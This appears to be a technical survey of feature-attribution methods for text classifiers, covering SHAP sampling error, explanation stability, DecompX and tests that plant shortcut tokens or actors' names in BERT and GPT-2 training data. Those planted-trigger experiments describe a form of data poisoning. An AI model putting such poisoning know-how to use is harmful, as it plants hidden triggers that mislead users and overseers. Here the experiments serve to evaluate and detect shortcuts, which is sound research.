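Because 25 is odd, the contributions can never cancel out completely, so the score for "bad" is positive in half the runs and negative in the other half. Two developers therefore have an even chance of disagreeing about whether the word counted for or against the review. In about one run in nine, "bad" gets a higher score than "not", whose true value is +1.

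Sampling error occurs when a word's effect depends on which other words are visible. A word that always adds the same amount would have no sampling error. This dependence is to be expected in BERT, whose main strength is reading words in context.

### Paying for stability

Drawing more samples reduces the error, but cutting it from 0.4 to 0.04 for "bad" would take 2,500 orders. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, propose stopping when the largest standard deviation of any score falls below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. In the "not bad" game the gap is 1, so sampling would have to continue for 40,000 orders, although only two different orders exist. Nobody would sample such a small game, but on a real review the same calculation provides error bars, which ordinary KernelSHAP lacks. The software can estimate the standard deviation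 from several smaller batches of the same masked copies, with almost no extra computation.

Covert and Lee also propose paired sampling, a remedy that takes less compute. For every masked copy, the software also runs the opposite copy, which shows the hidden tokens and hides the visible ones. The equivalent for SVS is using each order forwards and backwards. In the "not bad" game, one such pair gives "bad" −2 and +2, which average to the correct 0. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) proved in *Shapley Values* that one order and its reverse always give the exact values if features interact only in pairs.

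This guarantee fails for longer phrases. If a classifier responds only to the complete phrase "waste of time", whichever word is added last gets all the credit. An order and its reverse then give half the credit each to the first and last words in that order and none to the middle one, when each should get a third. Pairing still halves the variance compared with two independent orders. Covert and Lee did not test paired KernelSHAP on text, but on four tabular datasets they found that it needed 2.5 to 14 times fewer samples than the original, about 9 times fewer on average.

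Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why pairing works. Write S′ for the set of tokens that S hides. Any value function is then the sum of two parts:

- an odd part, [v(S) − v(S′)] / 2
- an even part, [v(S) + v(S′)] / 2

Only the odd part affects the Shapley values, and pairing keeps the even part from adding noise to the estimate. In the "not bad" game, the odd part is −0.5 for the blank text, +0.5 for "not", −0.5 for "bad" and +0.5 for the full review. In the odd part, "not" adds exactly 1 and "bad" adds exactly 0 in either order, so all the noise came from the even part.

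Fumagalli and colleagues also compared recent estimators on a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, using film-review excerpts of 14 tokens, short enough to compute exact values from all 16,384 partial versions. With 1,440 model calls, LeverageSHAP, an improved KernelSHAP, had about an eighth of the squared error of sampling orders. Their own OddSHAP, which adds important interactions between words to the regression, had about a thirteenth. An earlier method that first approximates the classifier with decision trees did best, with a twentieth. These are large gains, but they took about 100 calls per token, and at that rate a 200-token review would need 20,000. Another method, which assumes that five or more features never interact, did well on most models built from decision trees but badly on DistilBERT, so interactions in text classifiers evidently go well beyond pairs.

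Some simpler text classifiers need no sampling. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) computes exact Shapley values for models whose output is a sum of products with one factor per feature. These include naive Bayes and logistic regression, if the output being explained is the odds, but not BERT.

### Training a model to predict the scores

Yang and colleagues tried to avoid sampling at explanation time. They computed SVS-25 scores for thousands of texts and trained a second BERT to predict the scores directly from the words, an approach called amortisation. The trained model explains a review in under 50 milliseconds, compared with 3.47 seconds for KS-200, and gives the same scores every time. They measured its accuracy against SVS-25 scores as a substitute for the exact values.

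| Method | Yelp: correlation with SVS-25 | MNLI: correlation with SVS-25 |
|---|---|---|
| KS-200 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| KS-2000 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| KS-8000 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| SVS with 2 orders | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| SVS with 3 orders | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Amortised model | 0.61 | 0.42 |

So the predictions are about as good as estimates from three random orders on Yelp and two on MNLI. This is impressive for a single pass through a model, but the predictions are still far from the converged values.

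Yang and colleagues found that about 5,000 training reviews were enough for good results on Yelp. At 183.72 seconds per review, computing the scores takes about 255 hours on one A100 graphics processor, and each new classifier needs a new set of scores. The total time drops below that of running KS-2000 on every review only after about 27,500 explanations. *Stochastic Amortization* (2024) proposes training on noisier scores that take less computation, which can work because random errors tend to average out over many examples.

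FastSHAP, a related method, learns from masked copies without computing scores in advance. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) uses a similar method for models that answer questions about images, because KernelSHAP can need thousands of model calls per input for an accurate estimate. When Yang and colleagues adapted FastSHAP to BERT, memory limits allowed only 32 masked copies per text. After three days of training, their version reached a correlation of just 0.18 on Yelp.

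An explanation that never changes can still be wrong. Amortisation moves the effect of the random seed from each explanation to the training of the second model. Two such models, trained on the same Yelp data with different seeds, had a correlation of 0.76. These models also learn which scores words usually get, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the models may miss important but rare tokens. This is a serious drawback for developers looking for shortcuts, since a shortcut may well be a rare name. Running a few extra SVS orders for the review being explained can help, but it brings back some of the computation and randomness.

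None of these remedies changes what a Shapley value means. Even a fully converged heat-map leaves "bad" uncoloured, which would mislead a developer who wants to know how the prediction would change if the word were removed.

### Same predictions, different classifiers

Taking more samples also cannot remove differences between one trained classifier and another. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) compares pairs of classifiers that differ only in the random starting values of the layers on top of the pretrained encoder. The pairs cover 16 combinations of four encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each) and four datasets (two of film reviews, one of financial headlines and one of biographies). The two classifiers in a pair agreed on 88% to 98% of labels, depending on the combination.

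The researchers then compared the top quarter of tokens in the two explanations, using only texts on which the classifiers agreed. They measured overlap with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two random lists would score about 14%. As a control, they compared each classifier with a copy whose top layers they had reset to random values. They call this copy "untrained", although it kept the trained classifier's encoder.

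| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained classifier and reset copy |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input) | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

Some texts are far from the averages of 56% to 68%. For one sentence, which praises a film as a "deftly wrought suspense yarn", both classifiers predicted "positive". The gradient's top six tokens included "substance", "coloring" and "movie" for one classifier, and "heart", "suspense" and pieces of "deftly" for the other. The two lists shared only "at" and "yarn". For another sentence, the two lists were identical.

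The researchers count such differences as a failure of the explanation methods, on the principle that functionally equivalent models should get the same explanations. But these classifiers were not equivalent. They disagreed on 2% to 12% of labels and may have differed more in their probabilities. The gradient and integrated gradients involve no random sampling here, so a difference in their scores reflects a real difference between the classifiers. One possible reason, which the researchers also suggest, is that a review may praise a film in several ways, so each classifier can rely on different words. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports a similar effect outside text. Across 50 models trained on the same data with different seeds, the order of importance was unstable for 23% of feature pairs.

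For KernelSHAP, the cause is less clear, because sampling noise could account for part of the disagreement. When Yang and colleagues reran KS-2000 on a single unchanged Yelp classifier, the runs shared only 4.38 of their top ten tokens. Hwang and colleagues separate the two causes by first changing the explainer's seed with the model fixed, then retraining the model with the explainer's settings fixed. On their tabular data, retraining generally mattered more for small datasets and the explainer's seed for large ones. An auditor of one deployed classifier needs only the first test, because what a differently trained classifier would have highlighted doesn't matter. A researcher who wants to know which words signal a good review in general needs both.

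The reset copies raise the opposite concern, that the explanation stayed the same although the model changed. The gradient's top tokens overlapped as much with those of a reset copy as with those of a second trained classifier. But the reset BERT for SST-2 could still separate the two classes to some extent, since it was right only 21% of the time and reversing its answers would have made it right 79% of the time. The size of a gradient has no sign, so it cannot distinguish a classifier from one that gives the opposite answers. KernelSHAP's signed scores can, which may explain part of its drop to 29%. Reversed answers cannot be the whole explanation, because the same pattern appeared on the biographies, where there are 28 classes and the reset copies were right at most 3% of the time.

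The researchers also criticise the methods for beating random scores on the reset copies. They replaced tokens with the unknown token, starting from the top of each ranking, until the predicted label changed. For the reset BERT on SST-2, this took 26% of the tokens with KernelSHAP's ranking and 49% with a random one. This seems to count in KernelSHAP's favour, because a model with random top layers still computes its output from the words, and a faithful method should find the words that affect that output most, even if the output makes no sense.

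### Swapping a few words

Small edits to a text can also change its explanation. Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, replaced up to four words per text with supposed synonyms, using 200 texts each from SST-2, Yelp and AG News. They searched for the swaps that changed the token ranking most, while aiming to keep BERT's predicted probability within 0.1 of the original, so the rank correlations below are close to the worst case.

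| Method | SST-2 | Yelp | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.850 | 0.798 | 0.843 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.729 | 0.793 | 0.761 |
| Hiding one word at a time | 0.604 | 0.662 | 0.609 |
| LIME | 0.458 | 0.002 | 0.115 |
| Random scores | −0.343 | −0.254 | −0.392 |

Sampling noise may explain some of LIME's apparent instability on Yelp and AG News. The random scores have nothing to do with the text, so their correlation should be about 0 on average. It is negative because the search picked the swaps that happened to come with the most different ranking. LIME drew at most 800 random masked copies per text in this experiment. Unless the software reused the same seed, the search could also have picked swaps for which LIME's ranking differed because of sampling noise. Explaining the unedited text again with a second seed would show how much of the drop is due to noise. Yin and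 colleagues did not include SHAP, but its sampled versions would face the same problem.

Hiding one word at a time involves no sampling, so its correlations of 0.60 to 0.66 must come from changes in how the classifier responds to losing each word. This is plausible because many of the swaps were not really synonyms. "This is a film well worth seeing" became "This is a films well worth staring". In a news story, "billion" became "trillion" and General Motors became "comprehensive motors". BERT's predicted probability barely moved in either case, but the model may have reached nearly the same output in a different way. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that it would take further analysis to tell whether a low score is due to the model or the explanation method.

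High stability is not evidence of faithfulness either. A method that ranked tokens from left to right would get a perfect stability score. Gradient size was the most stable of the established methods in this test, but it was also the one whose top tokens hardly depended on whether a classifier's top layers were trained or random.

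## Planted shortcuts: whether gradients, integrated gradients and LIME find them

To test whether a method highlights the right words, researchers need to know which words the classifier relies on. They can arrange this by planting a shortcut in the training data, such as a made-up word that always comes with a positive label. A faithful method should then rank that word first. In BERT, ranking words by the size of their gradients found the planted words almost every time, while integrated gradients often missed them, even though that method has much more theory behind it.

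### From a gradient to one number

Here f is the logit of the class in question and xᵢ is the embedding of token i. The gradient ∇ᵢf lists the slope of f with respect to each of the 768 numbers in xᵢ. If a slope is 3, a small increase in that number raises the logit by about three times as much. A single backward pass through the network computes the slopes for every token, so gradients take far less computation than SHAP or LIME.

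The software must turn a word's 768 slopes into one number to colour the word. The table shows four ways to do this for an invented token whose embedding is (4, 3) and whose slopes are (3, −4).

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 3 + 4 | 7 |
| L2 norm | √(3² + 4²) | 5 |
| Mean | (3 − 4) / 2 | −0.5 |
| Gradient times input | 3 × 4 + (−4) × 3 | 0 |

The L1 and L2 norms of the gradient are unsigned. The L2 norm is the fastest rate at which the logit can change as the embedding moves. The mean only measures how the logit changes when all the numbers in the embedding rise by the same amount. That direction has no special meaning, and positive and negative slopes tend to cancel. Gradient times input estimates how much the token's embedding adds to the logit compared with a vector of zeros, assuming the slopes stay constant between the two. Here it gives 0, although the logit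 is very sensitive to the token.

These rankings are the same whether we explain the probability or the logit. For a classifier with a single logit f and a probability p = 1 / (1 + e^−f), each slope of p is p(1 − p) times the corresponding slope of f. This factor is the same for every token, so it rescales the scores without changing their order.

### Saturation and the path from a baseline

A gradient describes the classifier only at the text itself, which is a problem when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a function of one variable:

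f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. If the input is 2 and the baseline is 0, the change in x causes the whole rise. But the function is flat at 2, so the gradient and gradient times input are both 0. This flattening, called saturation, also affects gradients when a text classifier is very confident.

Integrated gradients avoid the problem by averaging the slopes along a straight path from a baseline b to the text x. In practice, software takes m equal steps along the path:

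IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σ ∇ᵢf( b + (k/m)(x − b) ), for k = 1 to m.

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope of 1/2 times the distance of 2 gives 1, the full rise. Five steps would give 0.8 and 25 would give 0.96.

Integrated gradients satisfy completeness when computed with infinitely many steps, so if the attributions don't add up to the correct total, the software took too few steps. This makes completeness a useful check for integrated gradients, unlike for SHAP. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, although a translation system needed up to 1,000.

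Shapley values add tokens one at a time, while integrated gradients move all tokens from a baseline to their actual values at the same rate. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that, among methods that use a single path, only the straight path always gives equal scores to two inputs with the same role and the same values. Sarpong and Commey point out that proofs of this kind fix the class of methods and the path in advance. The proofs also don't determine the baseline.

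For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a vector of zeros as the baseline. They acknowledge that it is not a valid input, but argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, so zero is a natural limit for them. With this baseline, they found that a question classifier had learned to treat the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

They relied on axioms because they could not find an experiment that distinguished a bad explanation from a good explanation of a badly behaved model. If the method had highlighted "charles" by mistake, the heat-map would have looked the same. Researchers can tell these cases apart by planting a shortcut.

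### Planting a rule the classifier must use

Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in three datasets. One was SST-2, whose sentences average 20 tokens. IMDB contains film reviews about ten times as long, and Toxicity contains Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. The researchers added new tokens to the vocabulary, so that nothing in the original data could contradict the rule, and used them in three ways:

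- **Single token:** one new token means class 0 and another means class 1.
- **Token in context:** these tokens determine the label only if a third new token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are in the text, and the one that comes first determines the label.

Bastings and colleagues give the example "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie", which belongs to class 0, the negative class, because "zeroa" comes before "onea". Without "onea", the sentence keeps its original positive label.

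To make a planted example, the researchers picked an existing text, chose a label at random and inserted the matching tokens at random positions. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token rules, they also put one of the tokens into some of the ordinary texts and left their labels unchanged, so the classifier could not treat a lone token as a signal.

They then confirmed with two accuracy checks that the BERT classifier had learned the rule. On test sets in which every text contained a shortcut, it was right at least 99.7% of the time. A BERT trained on the original data was right 50% of the time on the same texts, no better than guessing, so the other words were no help and the first classifier must have used the planted tokens. It had also learned the ordinary task, since its accuracy on normal texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

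These checks largely answer an objection in *AttributionLab* (2023), that a network trained on altered data may not use the features that researchers planted. The checks don't rule out that a classifier could learn only the token for class 1 and treat its absence as a sign of class 0. The ordinary texts in the training data do rule this out, because they contain neither token and the classifier has to judge the review itself.

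Bastings and colleagues measured precision at the top of each ranking. For a single token, this is the share of texts in which the method ranks the planted token first. For the two-token rules, it is the average share of the two planted tokens that appear in the top two. A method that always finds one token and never the other scores 0.5.

### What the methods found in BERT

The table shows precision for several versions of the methods, all of which explain the logit. The LIME scores come from 3,000 copies of each text in which the unknown token replaces some of the words.

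| Data and rule | Gradient, L2 | Gradient, mean | Gradient times input | IG from [MASK] | IG from [PAD] | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, single | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| SST-2, context | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| SST-2, ordered | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| IMDB, single | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.99 |
| IMDB, context | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
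| IMDB, ordered | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Toxicity, single | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Toxicity, context | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Toxicity, ordered | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

The L2 norm of the gradient scored at least 0.99 in seven of the nine settings and never fell below 0.87. The L1 norm did equally well. The mean of the same gradient scored only 0.34 to 0.46, including the version that explains the probability. Bastings and colleagues think this difference explains a puzzling result by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who used means and found single-token shortcuts in SST-2 only 12% to 13% of the time. Readers therefore can't judge a gradient explanation without knowing how the gradient was reduced to a single score per token.

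Integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline. With the single-token rule on IMDB, changing the baseline from [PAD] to [MASK] raised precision from 0.28 to 0.99, but on SST-2 [PAD] did slightly better. The choice between logit and probability also matters here, because the factor p(1 − p) changes along the path and gives most weight to the part where the classifier is undecided. With the [MASK] baseline, explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered single-token precision on Toxicity from 0.70 to 0.28.

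With the zero baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues recommended for text, integrated gradients had exactly the same precision as gradient times input in all nine settings. It made no difference whether Bastings and colleagues used 100 steps or 1,000. A likely cause is that BERT rescales every embedding to a standard size before the first layer. If the software shrinks the embedding before that point, BERT undoes most of the shrinking, and nearly every step gives the network the same input. The output would then change only very close to zero, where the steps may miss the change. Checking completeness should reveal this, because the scores would not add up to the difference between the outputs for the text and the baseline.

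LIME found single tokens in at least 98% of texts but scored only 0.59 to 0.88 on the two-token rules, perhaps because its linear formula has no term for two words acting together. Using more partial copies helped up to a point. For single tokens on Toxicity, precision was 0.67 with 100 copies, 0.98 with 1,000 and 1.00 with 3,000. Results also depended on how words were hidden. For the token in context on SST-2, LIME scored 0.88 with the unknown token, 0.62 with [MASK] and 0.63 with deletion. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the unknown token did better because, unlike [MASK], it occurs during fine-tuning.

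Agreement between the planted rule and a text's original label can't explain much of LIME's difficulty with pairs. When the two agree, LIME may be right to give some planted tokens a low score. For example, if a glowing review also contains a planted rule for "positive", hiding one of the tokens leaves a glowing review, and the prediction may barely change. But Bastings and colleagues got very similar results when they repeated the test on texts in which the planted rule always contradicted the original label.

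### The right token with the wrong sign

Gradient times input looks almost useless in the table, but the mean ranks that Bastings and colleagues also published suggest that it did notice the planted tokens. For single tokens on IMDB, it ranked the planted token first in 59% of texts, yet the token's average rank across all texts was 106. In the other 41%, its average rank must therefore have been about 257. The same calculation works for the other datasets:

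| Dataset | Planted token ranked first | Average rank, all texts | Average rank in the remaining texts | Approximate text length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 29% | 17 | 24 | 21 |
| IMDB | 59% | 106 | 257 | 239 |
| Toxicity | 41% | 33 | 55 | 53 |

The lengths in the last column are estimated from the planted token's average rank under random scores in another network. That network takes whole words as input, so BERT's texts are a little longer than the estimates. Allowing for this, the planted token apparently ranked either at the very top or close to the very bottom. Gradient times input gave it a large score in nearly every text, but often with the wrong sign.

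A developer who ranked the tokens by absolute score would probably have found most of these shortcuts. But anyone who relied on the colours to tell positive scores from negative ones would have mistaken the token that decided the prediction for the strongest evidence against it. This weakness is easy to overlook because signed scores appear to offer more information than unsigned ones.

*DBR* (2025), a method for training language models to rely less on shortcuts, picks out suspicious tokens with a version of integrated gradients that Bastings and colleagues did not test. It uses a zero baseline but takes the L2 norm of each token's 768 products instead of adding them up. This avoids any problem with signs, but the scores no longer satisfy completeness. It is not known whether this version finds the right tokens as reliably as the plain gradient.

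### A different network, a different winner

Bastings and colleagues repeated the experiment with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word, here in both directions. The LSTM learned the planted rules as well as BERT did, but the methods ranked differently. The averages below cover all nine settings and again use the logit.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
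| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| IG from zero | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.83 | 0.85 |

In the LSTM, the L2 norm usually found only one of the two tokens in a pair, and for single tokens on Toxicity it scored just 0.37. Bastings and colleagues suggest that gradients are less noisy in BERT because each layer adds its result to the incoming vector instead of replacing it. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. LIME was the only method that did about equally well on both networks, so it is a reasonable choice for a developer who has an unfamiliar model and is only looking for single-word shortcuts.

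Good results on an easy shortcut did not carry over to harder ones either. Gradient times input found every single-token shortcut in the LSTM, but its precision for the token-in-context shortcut on IMDB was 0.35. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) concludes that results from planted shortcuts cannot be generalised to the models and datasets that people want to explain. The quality of explanations also differed between model families in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), which uses a grammar parser to determine the correct tokens.

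Each result comes from one trained classifier and one run, although retraining can change an explanation considerably. All the tasks were in English and had two classes. The shortcuts were all particular words, whereas a real classifier might rely on a text's length or grammar. Bastings and colleagues therefore recommend the L2 norm only to people who use BERT and want to know whether a simple combination of tokens could determine the label. Their evidence for that use is strong. The score doesn't show which class a token favours, but a developer can find out by deleting the token and running the classifier again.

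### Articles, pronouns and film stars

"Zeroa" is an unusual word, and BERT learned its embedding from scratch, when the word had little use outside the rule. Shortcuts in real data are more likely to be ordinary words with their own meanings, so several researchers have built tests that use such words.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels. They changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in the reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Since the labels were random, only these articles could predict them, so a classifier that was right more than 97% of the time must have relied on the articles.

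The classifier was an LSTM with attention, whose weights determine how much each word contributes to a summary of the review. Many people read these weights as an explanation. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, so the weights barely revealed the rule. In a variant where only the articles in the first half of each review matched the label, those articles received an average of 15.9% of the attention over eleven training runs. The standard deviation was 25.7 percentage points, even though every classifier had learned the rule. Bastings and colleagues did not include attention in their comparison, but this spread shows how misleading a single run can be.

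In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested explanations of BERT. They wrote male, female and non-binary versions of 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia plot summaries and trained BERT to tell the versions apart. In one dataset, for example, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" became "He touches the heart of his Uncle". Because the versions differ only in their gendered words, a correct explanation should put its weight on those words.

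The explanations improved when Wilming and colleagues fine-tuned or retrained more of BERT's layers, especially the embeddings, although the classifiers were about equally accurate. The improvement may be due as much to differences between the classifiers as to the attribution methods. BERT's original training data contains many associations between gender and other words, such as occupation names. A classifier that keeps the original embeddings may still respond to these associations, and a faithful method should show some of that response. Wilming and colleagues define a correct explanation by which words are statistically linked to the label, and these may differ from the words the model uses.

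The test closest to a real audit comes from Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. They planted actors' names in IMDB reviews, which they had shortened to two sentences. In one version, Morgan Freeman appeared only in positive training reviews and Adam Sandler only in negative ones. The classifier was GPT-2, an older model from the family that generates text, and they inserted the names into only 0.3% of the training reviews. The effect on its accuracy was still large:

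| Test reviews | With the "good" actor | With the original actor | With the "bad" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the classifier misclassified nearly every negative review that mentioned the actor associated with positive reviews. When only 80% of a name's mentions were in one class, accuracy still fell by 4 percentage points on reviews that went against the pattern.

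Eshuijs and colleagues tested the explanations on 1,000 positive reviews, explaining each one twice, first with the "bad" actor's name and then with a random name of the same length and gender. A useful method should score the planted name noticeably higher than the random one. Comparing the two is fairer than looking only at the planted name, because some methods might highlight any name.

LIME separated planted names from random ones better than integrated gradients did, and about as well as head-based token attribution (HTA), Eshuijs and colleagues' own method. HTA finds the parts of the attention layers that push the output towards a label, then traces their input back to individual tokens. It needs only one run of the model, while LIME needed thousands. HTA also left a wider gap than LIME between planted and random names, which makes it easier to choose a threshold. The researchers used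 the absolute size of the scores, so wrong signs cannot explain why integrated gradients did worst.

They did not test the L2 norm of the gradient, which clearly performed best in BERT, so their results don't show whether it would also find a real name in GPT-2. A weakness of HTA is that it would highlight a full stop that carries the meaning of a whole sentence. This may happen in GPT-2 because later tokens can take in information from earlier ones.

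### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The researchers in all of these experiments knew which token to look for, but a developer usually doesn't, and may see nothing odd about an actor's name being highlighted in a film review. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem with image classifiers. It compared models trained to rely on a visible mark, such as a hospital tag in hand X-rays, with normal models that ignored the mark.

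On tagged X-rays, the heat-maps from the gradient, integrated gradients and two related methods pointed to the tag if the model relied on it. Their similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But the maps for normal models, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61. On photos of dogs, the plain gradient's map was slightly closer to the ideal for the normal model (0.76) than for the model that relied on the tag (0.71).

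Such false alarms could affect text too. Bastings and colleagues did not report how the gradient ranks the planted tokens in a classifier that never learned the rule. If it ranks them first there as well, part of its success may come from a tendency to highlight unusual tokens. The gradient's results on reset classifiers, described in the previous section, give some reason for concern. Inserting "zeroa" into reviews for an ordinary BERT would be an easy test.

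Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. For a model that relied on a shortcut, people who saw no explanation gave a median rating of 4. Those who saw SmoothGrad heat-maps gave a median of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts. Only the group that received the warning and used a method that tests for a concept the user names rejected the model, with a median of 2. A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some explanation methods may be able to reveal unknown shortcuts.

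Another, simpler obstacle with text is that a heat-map can only highlight words that are in the text. If a planted name is as rare in the reviews a developer inspects as it was in the GPT-2 training data (0.3%), fifty randomly chosen explanations have only about a 14% chance of including it even once. Bastings and colleagues propose combining the scores from many texts to find suspicious patterns automatically. For a method that needs little compute, like the gradient, this seems a better use than reading heat-maps one at a time.

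### The missing tests of SHAP and DecompX

Bastings and colleagues tested neither SHAP nor DecompX, which appeared only in 2023. Some later experiments tested SHAP on planted shortcuts, but none provides a direct comparison with the precision figures above.

*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) planted shortcuts in Yelp reviews and computed SHAP values for a BERT classifier on 100 test reviews that contained them. On average, planted single terms had relatively large positive values for the label they had accompanied in training and relatively large negative values for the label at the other end of the scale. The values shrank as the researchers weakened the link between the shortcut and the label. SHAP therefore responds to shortcuts in the right direction and roughly in proportion to their strength. But someone reading a single heat-map needs to know how often the planted token ranks first,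 and an average over 100 reviews doesn't show that. KernelSHAP is unstable when it uses few samples, which could easily push the token down the ranking.

Zhou and colleagues included SHAP and LIME in their tests on images. They trained 100 models to distinguish similar bird species in photos. The labels were random, so only a planted change, such as a watermark or a blur, predicted them. SHAP did best of the five methods, but when the altered area covered 40% of the image, SHAP assigned it only 69% of the total score on average, when nearly all of it should have gone there. The methods also tended to detect a watermark more easily than its absence, even when the absence was the reason for the prediction.

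*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a similar imbalance in a language model. The experiment used 100 pairs of texts with small, known edits, and scored internal features of GPT-2 Small instead of tokens. SHAP ranked an affected feature above a random one 79% of the time when an edit inserted something, but only 52% of the time when an edit removed something, where chance would give 50%. The figures for integrated gradients were 79% and 51%. A classifier that treats a missing word as a signal may therefore be especially hard to detect with either method.

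There seems to be no published test of DecompX with planted shortcuts. *DecompX* (2023) evaluates the method by masking the tokens it ranks highest and measuring how much the prediction changes. The protocol of Bastings and colleagues could be used to test whether DecompX finds "zeroa", since their modified datasets and models are public.

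## DecompX: dividing a prediction among the tokens layer by layer

DecompX divides each of a classifier's logits among the tokens of the text. It runs the classifier once on the complete text and follows each token's part of the internal vectors from the embeddings to the output. The classifier never has to score masked text, and repeated runs give the same scores because DecompX draws no random samples. To make the parts add up exactly to the logit, DecompX treats several quantities inside the network as constants, although they depend on the text. If a token matters mainly because it changes one of those quantities, its score can be close to zero even when removing it would change the prediction.

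### From attention weights to GlobEnc

Researchers first looked for such shares in the attention weights, which BERT uses to mix information from different positions. But these weights multiply vectors of different lengths. If "the" has a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 1, it contributes a vector of length 0.6, while "superb", with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 10, contributes one of length 2. In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues therefore proposed measuring the length, or norm, of each weighted vector. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) recounts their finding that a model may give a high weight to a token with a small norm, particularly when the token is a frequent word that carries little information.

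Attention is also only one part of a layer, which is why *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) argues against using attention weights alone as an explanation. A residual connection adds the incoming vector to the output of the attention part, so the new vector at "good" keeps much of the old one. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021), Kobayashi and colleagues compared how much of a new vector came from other positions with how much came from the same position, and found that the other positions contributed considerably less than half.

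These measurements describe one layer at a time. To combine twelve layers, researchers used rollout, a method by Abnar and Zuidema that multiplies the layers' tables of shares together. If 30% of the vector at "good" comes from "very" in one layer, and 50% of [CLS] comes from the position of "good" in the next, then "very" contributes 15% of [CLS] through this route. The original version of rollout uses raw attention weights and assumes that the residual connection always supplies half.

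*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) replaced the raw attention weights with norms that account for the residual connections and both of the layer's normalisation steps. The paper compared several versions with a gradient-based score, the L2 norm of the elementwise product of the gradient and the embedding. The table gives the average rank correlations for BERT on film reviews, sentence pairs and posts labelled for hate speech.

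| What rollout combines | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Attention weights, residual fixed at half | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Norms of weighted vectors | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Norms and measured residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Norms, residual and first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| GlobEnc (both normalisations) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

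Raw attention weights barely correlated with the gradient scores. Including only the first normalisation gave a lower correlation than including neither, so accounting for more of the network does not always improve the result. However, these correlations only measure agreement with another attribution method. The gradient norm is a reasonable benchmark for BERT because its plain version was good at finding planted words, but nobody had tested the version used here on planted words.

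ALTI, a rival method from *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022), uses distances instead of norms. A token's part counts for more the closer it lies to the full output of the attention block. This helps because a long vector may point away from the output it contributes to.

### What a single number loses

GlobEnc and ALTI split the vectors within each layer, but they reduce each part to one number before the next layer. Suppose the vector at [CLS] has two numbers and is the sum of (3, 0) from "superb" and (0, 3) from "dull". Both parts have length 3, so each token gets half of the credit. If the next layer uses only the first number, everything it passes on comes from "superb". Rollout doesn't track the direction of the parts, so it still gives "dull" half of the credit.

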